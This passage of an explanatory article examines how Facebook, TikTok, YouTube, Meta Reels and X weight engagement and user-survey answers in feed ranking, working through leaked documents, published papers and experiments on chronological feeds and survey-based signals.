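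Facebook combined users' answers with behavioural data. In some experiments it had given certain posts a few more likes or comments, and it used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after each kind of response. It could therefore give a comment a high value partly because the comment encouraged its recipient to post again, which Facebook needed people to do.

The published values do not follow the survey closely. A significant comment was worth thirty likes, while the two reported multipliers cut the points by 50% and 70%. Unless Facebook multiplied close friends' points by a large number, the type of interaction affected the score much more than the relationship did. Ten significant comments from strangers were worth 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as 90 likes with no multiplier. The points were also the same whether the comments were friendly or insulting.

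Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note didn't mention asking people about the posts or about the comments they might leave on others' posts. The survey asked about giving and receiving feedback. Someone may be pleased to get a long comment on her holiday photos and still not want to read two strangers' long comments about immigration. MSI used survey answers to set the value of people's actions, but it did not predict whether a person would say she was glad to have seen a post.

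A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said MSI was based on a significant amount of research, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before the launch.

### What the 2018 change did

MSI mostly worked by Facebook's behavioural measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, although time on the platform declined. According to an internal note from November 2019, quoted by Metz, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. The accounts of time may differ because one covers the whole platform and the other only the feed.

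By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was combining MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

The survey evidence on the change is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. But Cunningham and colleagues cite other leaked results that compare people with and without MSI ranking. In a 2018 test, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Later results for satisfaction, relevance and whether the feed showed people who mattered to the user were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference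 in general well-being between those with the recent MSI changes and a group that had gone without them for six months.

The randomized comparisons are better evidence of MSI's direct effect on users, since opinions in the summer of 2018 could have fallen for many other reasons. They give little evidence that users with MSI ranking became more dissatisfied than users without it. They also don't show the noticeable improvement in people's well-being that Zuckerberg hoped for.

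However, these comparisons would miss any harm that came through publishers. If a newspaper writes angrier posts because MSI rewards them, people in the holdout see those posts too, so the difference between the two groups doesn't include harm that affects both.

Publishers appear to have responded in this way. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts on self-care and animals did poorly. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm. But in November a Facebook researcher checked his complaint and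 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The researcher found the same pattern when looking at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and they may prefer to blame Facebook for their tone. About 14 months after the change, NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, but Nieman Lab noted that such material might have risen without help from the algorithm.

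When Hagey and Horwitz published their findings, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that the company also said research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. That defense applies to conversations with friends, while the strongest internal criticism concerned comments and reshares of public posts.

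### How Facebook adjusted the points

Zuckerberg had publicly acknowledged part of the problem in 2018, when he wrote that people tend to interact more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This was an unusually direct official admission that engagement and survey answers moved in opposite directions for a whole class of posts. People may have interacted with these posts on impulse. Or they may have commented because they disliked the post, in which case their comments and survey answers agreed, and the mistake was to count a comment as approval.

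Facebook's data scientists looked for ways to weaken the effect. They focused on "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed a broader version. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A year later, in written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. The two positions are only partly consistent, since by Stepanov's account a team couldn't remove harmful posts if doing so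 would substantially reduce engagement.

In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics.

Facebook also lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction in its ranking. In 2018 the reaction was worth 5 points, as much as a "love" and five times as much as a like. Facebook later cut it to 1.5 points and in September 2020 announced internally that it would cut it to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and a planning document quoted by Metz shows that they consulted the communications department about which value would be "more externally defendable". Under Meta's current ranking (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021), an "angry" reaction counts against the post.

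### "Worth your time"

In April 2019 Facebook said it was asking people which posts they thought were worth their time. In May it began using the answers to predict which links each person would find worthwhile, and in August it extended the predictions to photos and videos, according to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019).

This question was closer than the MSI survey to what Facebook wanted to know, because it asked about the post someone had to spend time on. In separate surveys, Facebook asked users to name their closest friends, then looked for patterns associated with the answers, such as appearing in the same photos or checking in at the same places. It also asked how interested they were in a particular page and how important a group was to them. In July 2020 it began using surveys and records of people hiding or reporting posts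 to predict what each user would not want to see.

Survey answers also affected the weights of other predictions. Facebook (2021) wrote in an engineering post that it gave more weight to predicted actions that people said in surveys were more meaningful and worth their time. A "worth your time" answer could therefore raise a post's ranking directly, through a prediction of that answer, or indirectly, by increasing the weight on an action that tended to go with it.

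The official posts don't include results, but leaked documents do. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This suggests that people valued false political posts less than their engagement implied. The survey question wasn't about accuracy, so people may have found the posts tiresome without recognizing them as false.

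Facebook could also raise survey ratings with better behavioural data. In 2022 it tested a model that predicted whether a person would dislike a post from small signs of displeasure, such as clicking the X in the corner. Compared with a control group, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, and a measure of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so a system that learns mostly from the most frequent actions would give them little weight. In this test the rare negative signals were consistent with the survey answers, which suggests that the gap companies find between behaviour and stated preferences depends on which behaviour they count.

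Meta has continued to add surveys. In January 2026, PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reported on one about how well short videos match users' interests.

### "Good for the world" and "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, received fewer "good" answers and more "bad" answers than average. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the finding alarmed some employees.

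The question has a different purpose from "worth your time". People may enjoy a cruel joke and still think it bad for the world. They may also call an accurate report of a famine bad for the world because the famine is bad. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, that correlation isn't independent evidence that the measures were right, though the answers still came from users.

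Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. In November 2020, employees posted an internal summary of the experiments, which Roose and colleagues read. In early tests, the change reduced how much objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, which had "motivated us to try a different approach".

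In the next experiment, the team demoted more posts but demoted each one less. People saw more objectionable content than under the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this weaker version.

As an invented example, suppose 100 posts would each get 1,000 views. A strong version cuts the views of the worst five by 80%, while a weak version cuts the views of the worst twenty by 20%. Both remove 4,000 views, but the five worst posts still get a total of 1,000 views under the strong version and 4,000 under the weak one.

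The tests are some of the best public evidence that a platform gave up part of an improvement in survey-based ranking to protect retention. But Roose and colleagues do not report how far sessions fell, how long the tests ran, or how much objectionable content each version removed. Sessions might have fallen because people missed that content, or because fewer upsetting posts gave them less reason to keep checking the app. The length of the tests matters because, in a separate long-running Facebook experiment, the short-term effect of removing some quality scores later reversed.

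Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never made a News Feed change "solely" because of its impact on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority to make decisions. His statement doesn't contradict the summary. Facebook could consider many factors and still reject the stronger version because of its effect on sessions. Sessions are also a different metric from time spent.

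### Surveys of the whole experience

Meta ran user-level surveys alongside these questions about posts. One, called TRIPS, asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. An internal Instagram document that became an exhibit in a court case filed in 2023 describes another survey, which asked a random sample of users about 22 common kinds of bad experience, including some that broke no rules. Instagram gave this survey both to ordinary users and to a holdout group that did not get its well-being features, to see whether those features changed the answers.

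Such surveys can pick up changes that questions about single posts would miss. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes hadn't reduced how many people reported bullying, but had reduced how severe they said it was.

Broader questions were less useful for choosing between versions of a feed. Facebook asked people whether they thought it cared about them and whether they were satisfied with its products. The answers usually didn't differ significantly, even when Facebook tested major changes on large samples. An internal document called these measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

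### Twitter, X and "unregretted" time

The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 predicted ten actions. Eight raised a tweet's score:

- liking the tweet
- retweeting it
- replying to it
- replying and then getting a response from the author
- opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a tweet there
- opening the conversation and liking or replying to a tweet in it
- opening the conversation and staying for at least two minutes
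- watching at least half of a video

The other two lowered it. One was reporting the tweet, and the other combined asking to see less of something with muting or blocking the author.

None of the ten actions in Twitter's formula was a survey answer. The closest to a stated preference was a request to see less, which users make with a button. The formula counted some actions against a tweet, but users who disliked a tweet and took no action didn't lower its score.

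Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, has described its goal as maximizing "unregretted" user time. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the platform was promoting too much negativity, which increased total time spent but not unregretted time. Goodrow made the same distinction about late-night television, and it implies that viewing time alone is the wrong target. But Musk's phrase doesn't include a way to measure regret, and people can regret an hour of scrolling without having muted, blocked or reported anyone.

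The formula that X published in August 2026 uses far more predictions than the 2023 version. One of them is how long a viewer will spend on a post, and each expected second adds a little to the post's score. A viewer who is expected to spend a minute on a post therefore raises its score in the same way whether she will regret reading it or be glad she did, unless she is also likely to press one of the negative buttons.

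Twitter or X may have used surveys in ways that the code wouldn't reveal, for example to choose the weights or to judge a change before launch. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they were already using models of item-level survey answers, but the paper doesn't identify them. X would have to ask a random sample of its users to find out how much of their time is unregretted.

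## How rare survey answers become a ranking signal

Someone who scrolls past 300 videos in an evening might answer a survey question about one of them. To rank videos, the system needs a number for all 300, and for the many others it considered but didn't show. Platforms use a model to predict the missing survey answers.

To turn survey answers into a ranking signal, a platform picks views at random, asks users one question about each, and corrects for differences between users who answer and those who don't. It then trains a model to predict the answers, checks that the predictions aren't systematically too high or too low, and adds them to the ranking score. Engineers at TikTok, YouTube and Meta have described parts of this process and published some results, but they were writing about their own products and using data that nobody outside the companies can check.

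### Asking at random and correcting for who answers

TikTok places its surveys in the feed. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. In one, users say whether they liked a video they recently watched, disliked it, or neither. In the other, they say whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then gets a list of reasons, such as that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy or uninteresting.

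The platform has to survey a random sample of views, including views of videos that people skipped. Even then, some users answer far more often than others, so Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict how likely each user is to submit an answer. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has already submitted. They weighted each answer by one divided by that probability, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

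Suppose a platform asks 1,000 people about a video, half of them heavy users and half light users. Among heavy users 60% like the video, and among light users 30% do, so 45% like it overall. But only 20% of the heavy users and 4% of the light users answer. The platform gets 100 answers from heavy users, 60 of them favorable, and 20 from light users, 6 of them favorable. In total, 66 of the 120 answers are favorable, or 55%. If the platform counts each heavy user's answer 5 times and each light user's answer 25 times, both groups count as 500 people and the estimate falls to the correct 45%.

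The correction works here because the platform knows who is a heavy user, and nothing else affects who answers. If people who like a video are more willing to answer a question about it, the platform can't correct for that, because it doesn't know what the users who didn't answer thought. The large weights also make the estimate less stable. Each light user who answers in the example represents 25 people, so one mistaken answer moves the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

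### Training a model on few answers

A platform has far more clicks than survey answers, so a model trained on both at once can end up giving the answers little or no weight. The companies have handled this in different ways.

YouTube gave its main ranking model a separate set of satisfaction targets. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with engagement objectives, which cover clicks and how much people engage with a video, and satisfaction objectives, which cover likes and ratings. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the satisfaction objectives include survey data, and the system uses a neural network to predict survey responses.

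These objectives can conflict, since a video that attracts clicks may get poor ratings. Zhao and colleagues used a Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts, a network that contains several smaller networks, called experts. Each objective has its own gate, which sets how much its prediction relies on each expert. For instance, click and rating predictions can share an expert that identifies users who like football, but use different experts where clicks and ratings differ.

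Zhao and colleagues also had to correct for position bias in the behaviour they trained their model on. People click on the top video partly because it is at the top, so a model that ignored position would overestimate their interest in whatever the old system had put first. A small side network accounts for this effect so that the main network can learn about the videos themselves.

The system then combines all the predictions into one ranking score. Engagement and satisfaction stay separate until that step, so engineers can change the balance between them by adjusting the score's weights, without retraining the network. Zhao and colleagues reported substantial improvements in recommendation quality from their techniques.

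TikTok instead trains a separate model on survey answers alone. The model has one output for each answer it predicts, such as "I don't like it" or "sexually suggestive". To make up for the shortage of answers, the model starts with general-purpose numerical descriptions of users, videos and creators. When Yu and colleagues removed inputs one at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed the user's language, region or device. These are the same for every video in a person's feed, so they can change the order only in combination with information about the videos.

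### Checking the predictions and adding them to the score

A model can put videos in the right order and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. When a platform adds those probabilities to predicted likes and shares, a prediction that is 15% too high has the same effect as a weight that is 15% too large. Engineers call the check for this error calibration. Yu and colleagues divide the average prediction by the rate at which users actually gave the answer, then subtract one, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

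They check the order with AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a video the user complained about, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

For the question about sexual content, correcting for who answers raised the AUC from 0.753 to 0.781. The original predictions were 15% too high on average, and the corrected ones were 2% too high. But the errors were much larger among the quarter of users least likely to answer surveys, where the original model predicted only about a quarter of the actual complaints and the corrected model a little over half. This check covers only the reluctant users who did answer, and those who never answer may differ from them.

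In the last step, TikTok gives each predicted answer its own weight and adds it to the ranking score, alongside predicted likes and follows. A predicted complaint moves the video down only if its weight is negative. TikTok then shows the 8 to 10 videos with the highest scores.

After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Yu and colleagues attribute a 0.01% rise in long-term retention to one set of improvements to the model's design, but give no margin of error. They also report a strong correlation between the share of people who say they like a video and daily active users, but give no figure for it.

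In a separate live test, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%. When Yu and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse, the fall was 3.9%, which suggests that people who seldom answer surveys gained more from the change.

To check whether the model orders videos correctly for a particular person, TikTok would need that person's survey answers about several videos, which it rarely has. Yu and colleagues used the person's reports, dislikes, likes and shares instead. They could therefore confirm the personalized order only against behaviour, although TikTok ran the survey to learn what behaviour leaves out.

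### Asking whether Reels match people's interests

In a January 2026 engineering post, Meta described its User True Interest Survey for Reels, Facebook's short videos. In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks users to answer one question on a scale of 1 to 5. The question appears in the post both as "How well does this video match your interests?" and as "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta gets thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse.

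Meta counts a video's audio, production style and mood, along with the viewer's motivation, as part of the match between viewer and video. Someone who likes cooking may still not want to watch a recipe video in which the presenter shouts.

The main ranking model already predicts many actions for every video. Meta trained a small extra layer that uses those predictions, along with some new information about the user and the video, to estimate the probability that the user is satisfied. To simplify the task, Meta reduced the five possible survey answers to two. The layer has few parameters, so it needs far fewer answers than a full ranking model would. But because many of its inputs are predictions of behaviour, much of what it learns from the survey is how to interpret that behaviour. For example, it might learn that a likely share is better evidence of interest than a likely long view.

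Meta compared the layer with the rules it had previously used to infer interests.

| | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: of the videos labelled a match, the share that users also called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: of the videos users called a match, the share the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: the share of all labels that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The system's precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Social Media Today reported that its alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but that compares the old precision with the new accuracy.

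Meta doesn't give the share of answers that counted as a match, but the three percentages in each column fit together only if it was about 39%. Someone who labelled every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's older rules. Out of 1,000 answers, the new model would label about 411 videos a match, and about 260 of those labels would be correct. It would miss another 133 matches. This is a clear improvement on the older rules, but more than a third of the videos that the model labels a match are not matches according to the users.

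Meta uses the predictions at two stages. When the system gathers candidate videos, it uses the predictions to revise its profile of each user's interests and find more videos that fit. In the final ranking, it gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. This ranking can only reorder the candidates, so a niche video that isn't among them can't benefit from high predicted interest.

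In live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says retention improved but gives no figure. It doesn't define "total engagement", say how long the tests ran, or report margins of error.

The ratings in these tests came from users rather than the model, so they are evidence that people saw more videos they considered a match. But Meta had trained the model to raise ratings on this question, so the result doesn't show whether people would also have given better answers to a different one, such as whether their time was well spent.

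### Asking whether people will come back

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared that question with two others. All eight authors work at Meta. They ran the surveys in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, in a feed of recommended videos on a large social media platform that they don't name.

| What they asked | Range of answers | Answers received |
|---|---|---|
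| "How likely or unlikely are you to return to" the platform "to view more posts like this?" | Very likely to very unlikely | 63,708 |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | A great deal to not at all | 58,872 |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Completely to not at all | 76,263 |

The researchers call the first measure Retentive Relevance. Before using it, they interviewed eight Americans about how those people understood the survey question. The survey appeared directly after a video, whether the user had watched, skipped or reacted to it, with a small playable version of the video above the question. The researchers weighted the answers so that people who replied resembled those who didn't in age, region, time on the platform and activity, and limited the effect of extreme weights.

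Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65) with answers about whether a video was worth the user's time, and of 0.58 (0.56 to 0.60) with answers about interests. The surveys ran separately, so these correlations compare average answers about the same kinds of video, not two answers about one video. Bakhshi and colleagues printed intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70 in their 2025 preprint, but these can't be right because they exclude the correlations.

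The researchers then tested whether a survey answer helped predict if the user would return the next day, which meant watching more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model already included the user's activity over the past 28 days and that same day, their response to the video, what the video was about, and how long they had been on the platform. "Low-signal" users are those with little past engagement.

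| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues write that the gains were larger for low-signal users, which is true of the AUC, but accuracy rose more for users as a whole.

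Five percentage points is a lot for one answer about one video to add to a month of behaviour. The answer probably adds this much because it depends on the user as well as the video. A person who opens the app every morning can truthfully say she is likely to return after almost any video, and a person about to delete it can say the opposite. The other two questions aren't about returning, so their answers would not reflect this.

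That would make the answer useful for predicting which users come back, but less useful for ranking. If a user is equally likely to return whichever video she sees, the system can't use the prediction to rank one video above another. A ranking score has to compare videos for one user, but the test of next-day retention compares users with each other, so the live test is better evidence of whether the question helps with ranking.

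### The two-week live test

For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether a user would say they were likely or unlikely to return for more posts like a given video. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. If the predicted probability of a favorable answer was above 0.76, the video got a fixed boost. If it was below 0.38, the video lost points in proportion to the shortfall. In between, its score stayed the same.

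In an invented example, the boost is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.5 for each unit below the lower threshold. A video with a prediction of 0.80 gains 0.05, one at 0.50 gains nothing, and one at 0.20 loses 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20), or 0.09. Bakhshi and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would be correct. They accepted a much higher error rate for demotions than for boosts, although a mistaken demotion takes a video away from someone who would have wanted more like it.

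The test ran for 14 days, with these results.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Communication between users | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback of all kinds | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
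| Presses of "not interested" | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

Bakhshi and colleagues call the changes percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense, because sessions per user is a count and can't rise by a percentage point. A fall of 1.36 percentage points in reported content would also mean users had been reporting more than one item in a hundred.

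Read this way, the change produced about three extra sessions for every 10,000, though the true number could be from less than one to about six. An increase that small can matter to a company with billions of sessions, but no individual user would notice it. The falls in complaints were much larger relative to their margins of error. The table lists only the statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which other measures stayed the same.

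In the published version, Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test don't establish any longer-run value to users. They had claimed more in the preprint, where they described the question as a way to capture long-term intentions.

### How far to trust a predicted answer

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predicted answers and the actual ones is typically about 0.2, though it can be higher in certain cases. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, a correlation this low would mean that the model puts two randomly chosen videos in the same order as the answers about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

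Some of the shortfall is probably due to noise in the answers, since Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond to surveys at random, and no model can predict a random tap. The low figure is also compatible with TikTok's more impressive AUCs. If about 4% of answers are complaints, the predictions of a model with an AUC of 0.77 would have a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers, under standard assumptions. The model would usually rank a video that drew a complaint above one that didn't, but most of the videos it flagged would not have drawn one.

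A weak prediction can still improve a feed on average, because the system uses it for billions of choices. But its weakness is a good reason to give any one prediction little weight, as Meta did with its modest boosts. If a platform gave survey answers much more weight without first improving its predictions, it would often rank the wrong videos higher or lower.

Averages also hide differences between topics. Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same survey model performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics, or for different users. A weight that suits cat videos may then be too large for political ones. Platforms can address this by sending more surveys where the model does badly, but each extra survey interrupts someone. The problem isn't inevitable, though. Internal Facebook documents from 2019 describe a model that predicted whether users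 would consider a comment high or low quality, and report that such models performed well in languages other than English.

The wording of the question affects what the model learns, and this too varies by subject. For videos about motivation, learning or do-it-yourself projects, Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers about returning correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69 on average) than with "match your interests" (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the order reversed (0.51 for "worth your time" and 0.65 for "match your interests"). Changing the question would therefore tend to change which subjects a platform favors, even if every user answered honestly and the model predicted every answer correctly.

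### How many platforms do this

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they used survey models, which suggests that the practice is common. But *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, concludes that surveys as signals for recommendation are "far from pervasive". It reports that platforms often survey general sentiment without using the answers to optimize their feeds.

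The two findings can both be true. The workshop was about ranking with signals other than engagement, so the companies that attended were probably more interested in surveys than most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute looked at a wider range of services, including small ones. A platform can also count as using a survey model even if the model's weight in the ranking is close to zero.

Large platforms can collect far more survey answers than small ones. Suppose a platform asks about one view in 1,000 and 5% of people answer. A platform with 10 billion views a day would get 500,000 answers a day, enough to train a model and test changes to it, while one with a million views a day would get 50. A small platform could ask more often, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies worry about annoying users, as well as about inconsistent answers and the effort of designing good questions.

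The institute cites Pinterest as one example of a platform that takes surveys seriously. Pinterest asks users about qualities such as inspiration and personal relevance, and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that the company also published a "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals" to encourage others to use such signals, including in-app surveys. Neither account gives test results or a ranking weight. Evaluating a model before launch can stop a change that users dislike, but it doesn't by itself make predicted survey answers part of how feeds are ranked.

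The institute's other example is the dating app Hinge, which asks users whether they met a match in person and how the date went. Hinge can't learn either from swipes and messages, because the date happens away from the app. For most videos, the platform can at least record whether the person kept watching.

### Whether a question about returning measures satisfaction

Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no clear public evidence that ranking on survey answers improves retention. Several platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how the platform defined retention.

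A company can therefore try several questions and keep the one that best predicts return visits. Retentive Relevance comes close to this. Bakhshi and colleagues started from the outcome they wanted to predict, which they call a backwards-design approach. They asked users about their intentions, relying on a psychological theory that intentions are good predictors of what people do.

Platforms began to survey users because behaviour seemed an incomplete guide to what they value, but the more strictly a company selects questions for their ability to predict behaviour, the fewer disagreements it will find between answers and behaviour. The "worth your time" question failed this test because it didn't improve predictions of whether users would return the next day. That may be because people return to things that aren't worth their time, and a company that dropped the question would lose its evidence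 of this.

People can expect to return to something they regret watching. After watching late-night television, Cristos Goodrow might truthfully have said that he was likely to come back for more, even though he wished he had gone to bed. Only his regret would give a recommender a reason to show him something else. Similarly, a user who feels unable to stop watching a certain kind of video can accurately predict that she will return to it.

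Bakhshi and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that engagement signals fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". They changed this in the published abstract, writing that the signals fail to capture whether a recommendation supports a future return to the platform. This description of their aim fits the question better.

Still, the question measures more than retention. Answers about returning tend to be higher for the kinds of video that people call worth their time. In the live test, complaints fell much more than sessions rose, which is hard to explain if the model had only found videos that people watch compulsively. A company also has a commercial reason to keep a survey that raises retention. Facebook demoted posts that users considered bad for the world, but weakened the change because people opened the app less often.

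Companies can also decide in advance that they want the answers to predict something other than retention, and choose a question accordingly. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers correlated with their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion.

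To test whether ranking on Retentive Relevance makes people more satisfied, a company could ask users in both groups of the live experiment whether the videos they saw were worth their time, and compare the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues had already written that question and collected 76,263 answers to it, but they don't report this comparison.

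## Company experiments that ranked less by engagement

A two-week test can't show whether people will still use a changed feed a year later. Platforms have run much longer experiments, but mostly with simpler changes than survey-based ranking. Some companies removed most of the ranking for a group of users and showed them the newest posts first. YouTube and Facebook also tested giving more or less weight in the ranking to quality scores, such as a score for clickbait.

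Companies have published little about these experiments themselves. Most of the figures are public only through leaked documents, academic papers and books. Cunningham and colleagues collected many of them in a 2024 paper.

### Showing the newest posts first

A reverse-chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no ranking by predicted engagement. The versions that companies test are usually only roughly chronological, because they keep some quality filters and rules for variety. Cunningham and colleagues report these results:

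| Experiment | Length | Change compared with the normal feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent down 3%, and still falling at the end |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% on average |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years (results published in 2022) | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

The two Facebook tests took place in different years and may have used different feeds, so they can't show exactly how the effect grows. But a 3% loss that was still growing on day 10 is consistent with a much larger loss over three months. A company that stopped at day 10 would have badly underestimated the loss from a chronological feed.

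During the 2020 US presidential election, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran experiments with Meta to test whether the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds affected people's politics. They published the results in *Science* in 2023. A chronological feed changed how much political content people saw, and people used both apps less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

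Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* that Twitter randomly excluded 1% of its users from the ranked feed, creating a long-running holdout. The number of posts seen is a rough measure, since it also falls when someone reads fewer posts more carefully. Still, the difference in posts seen is large, and it can't be a brief reaction to an unfamiliar feed, because the holdout users had kept the old one.

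Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, but the public figures from all four experiments measure time spent or posts seen. Their evidence on retention comes from workshop participants from several platforms, who said that users with chronological feeds came back substantially less and that the effect lasted for months or years. They give no satisfaction results for any of the four experiments. People may have used the chronological feeds less because they found them worse, or because they found it easier to stop.

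### Switching the feed on and off at X

Outside researchers can run a similar experiment on X because the platform has offered both an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

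Before the experiment began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

The researchers combined people's answers about their use of X into one engagement index. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than those who stayed (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). This is a small effect, since a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. Of those who switched, 82.1% used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed.

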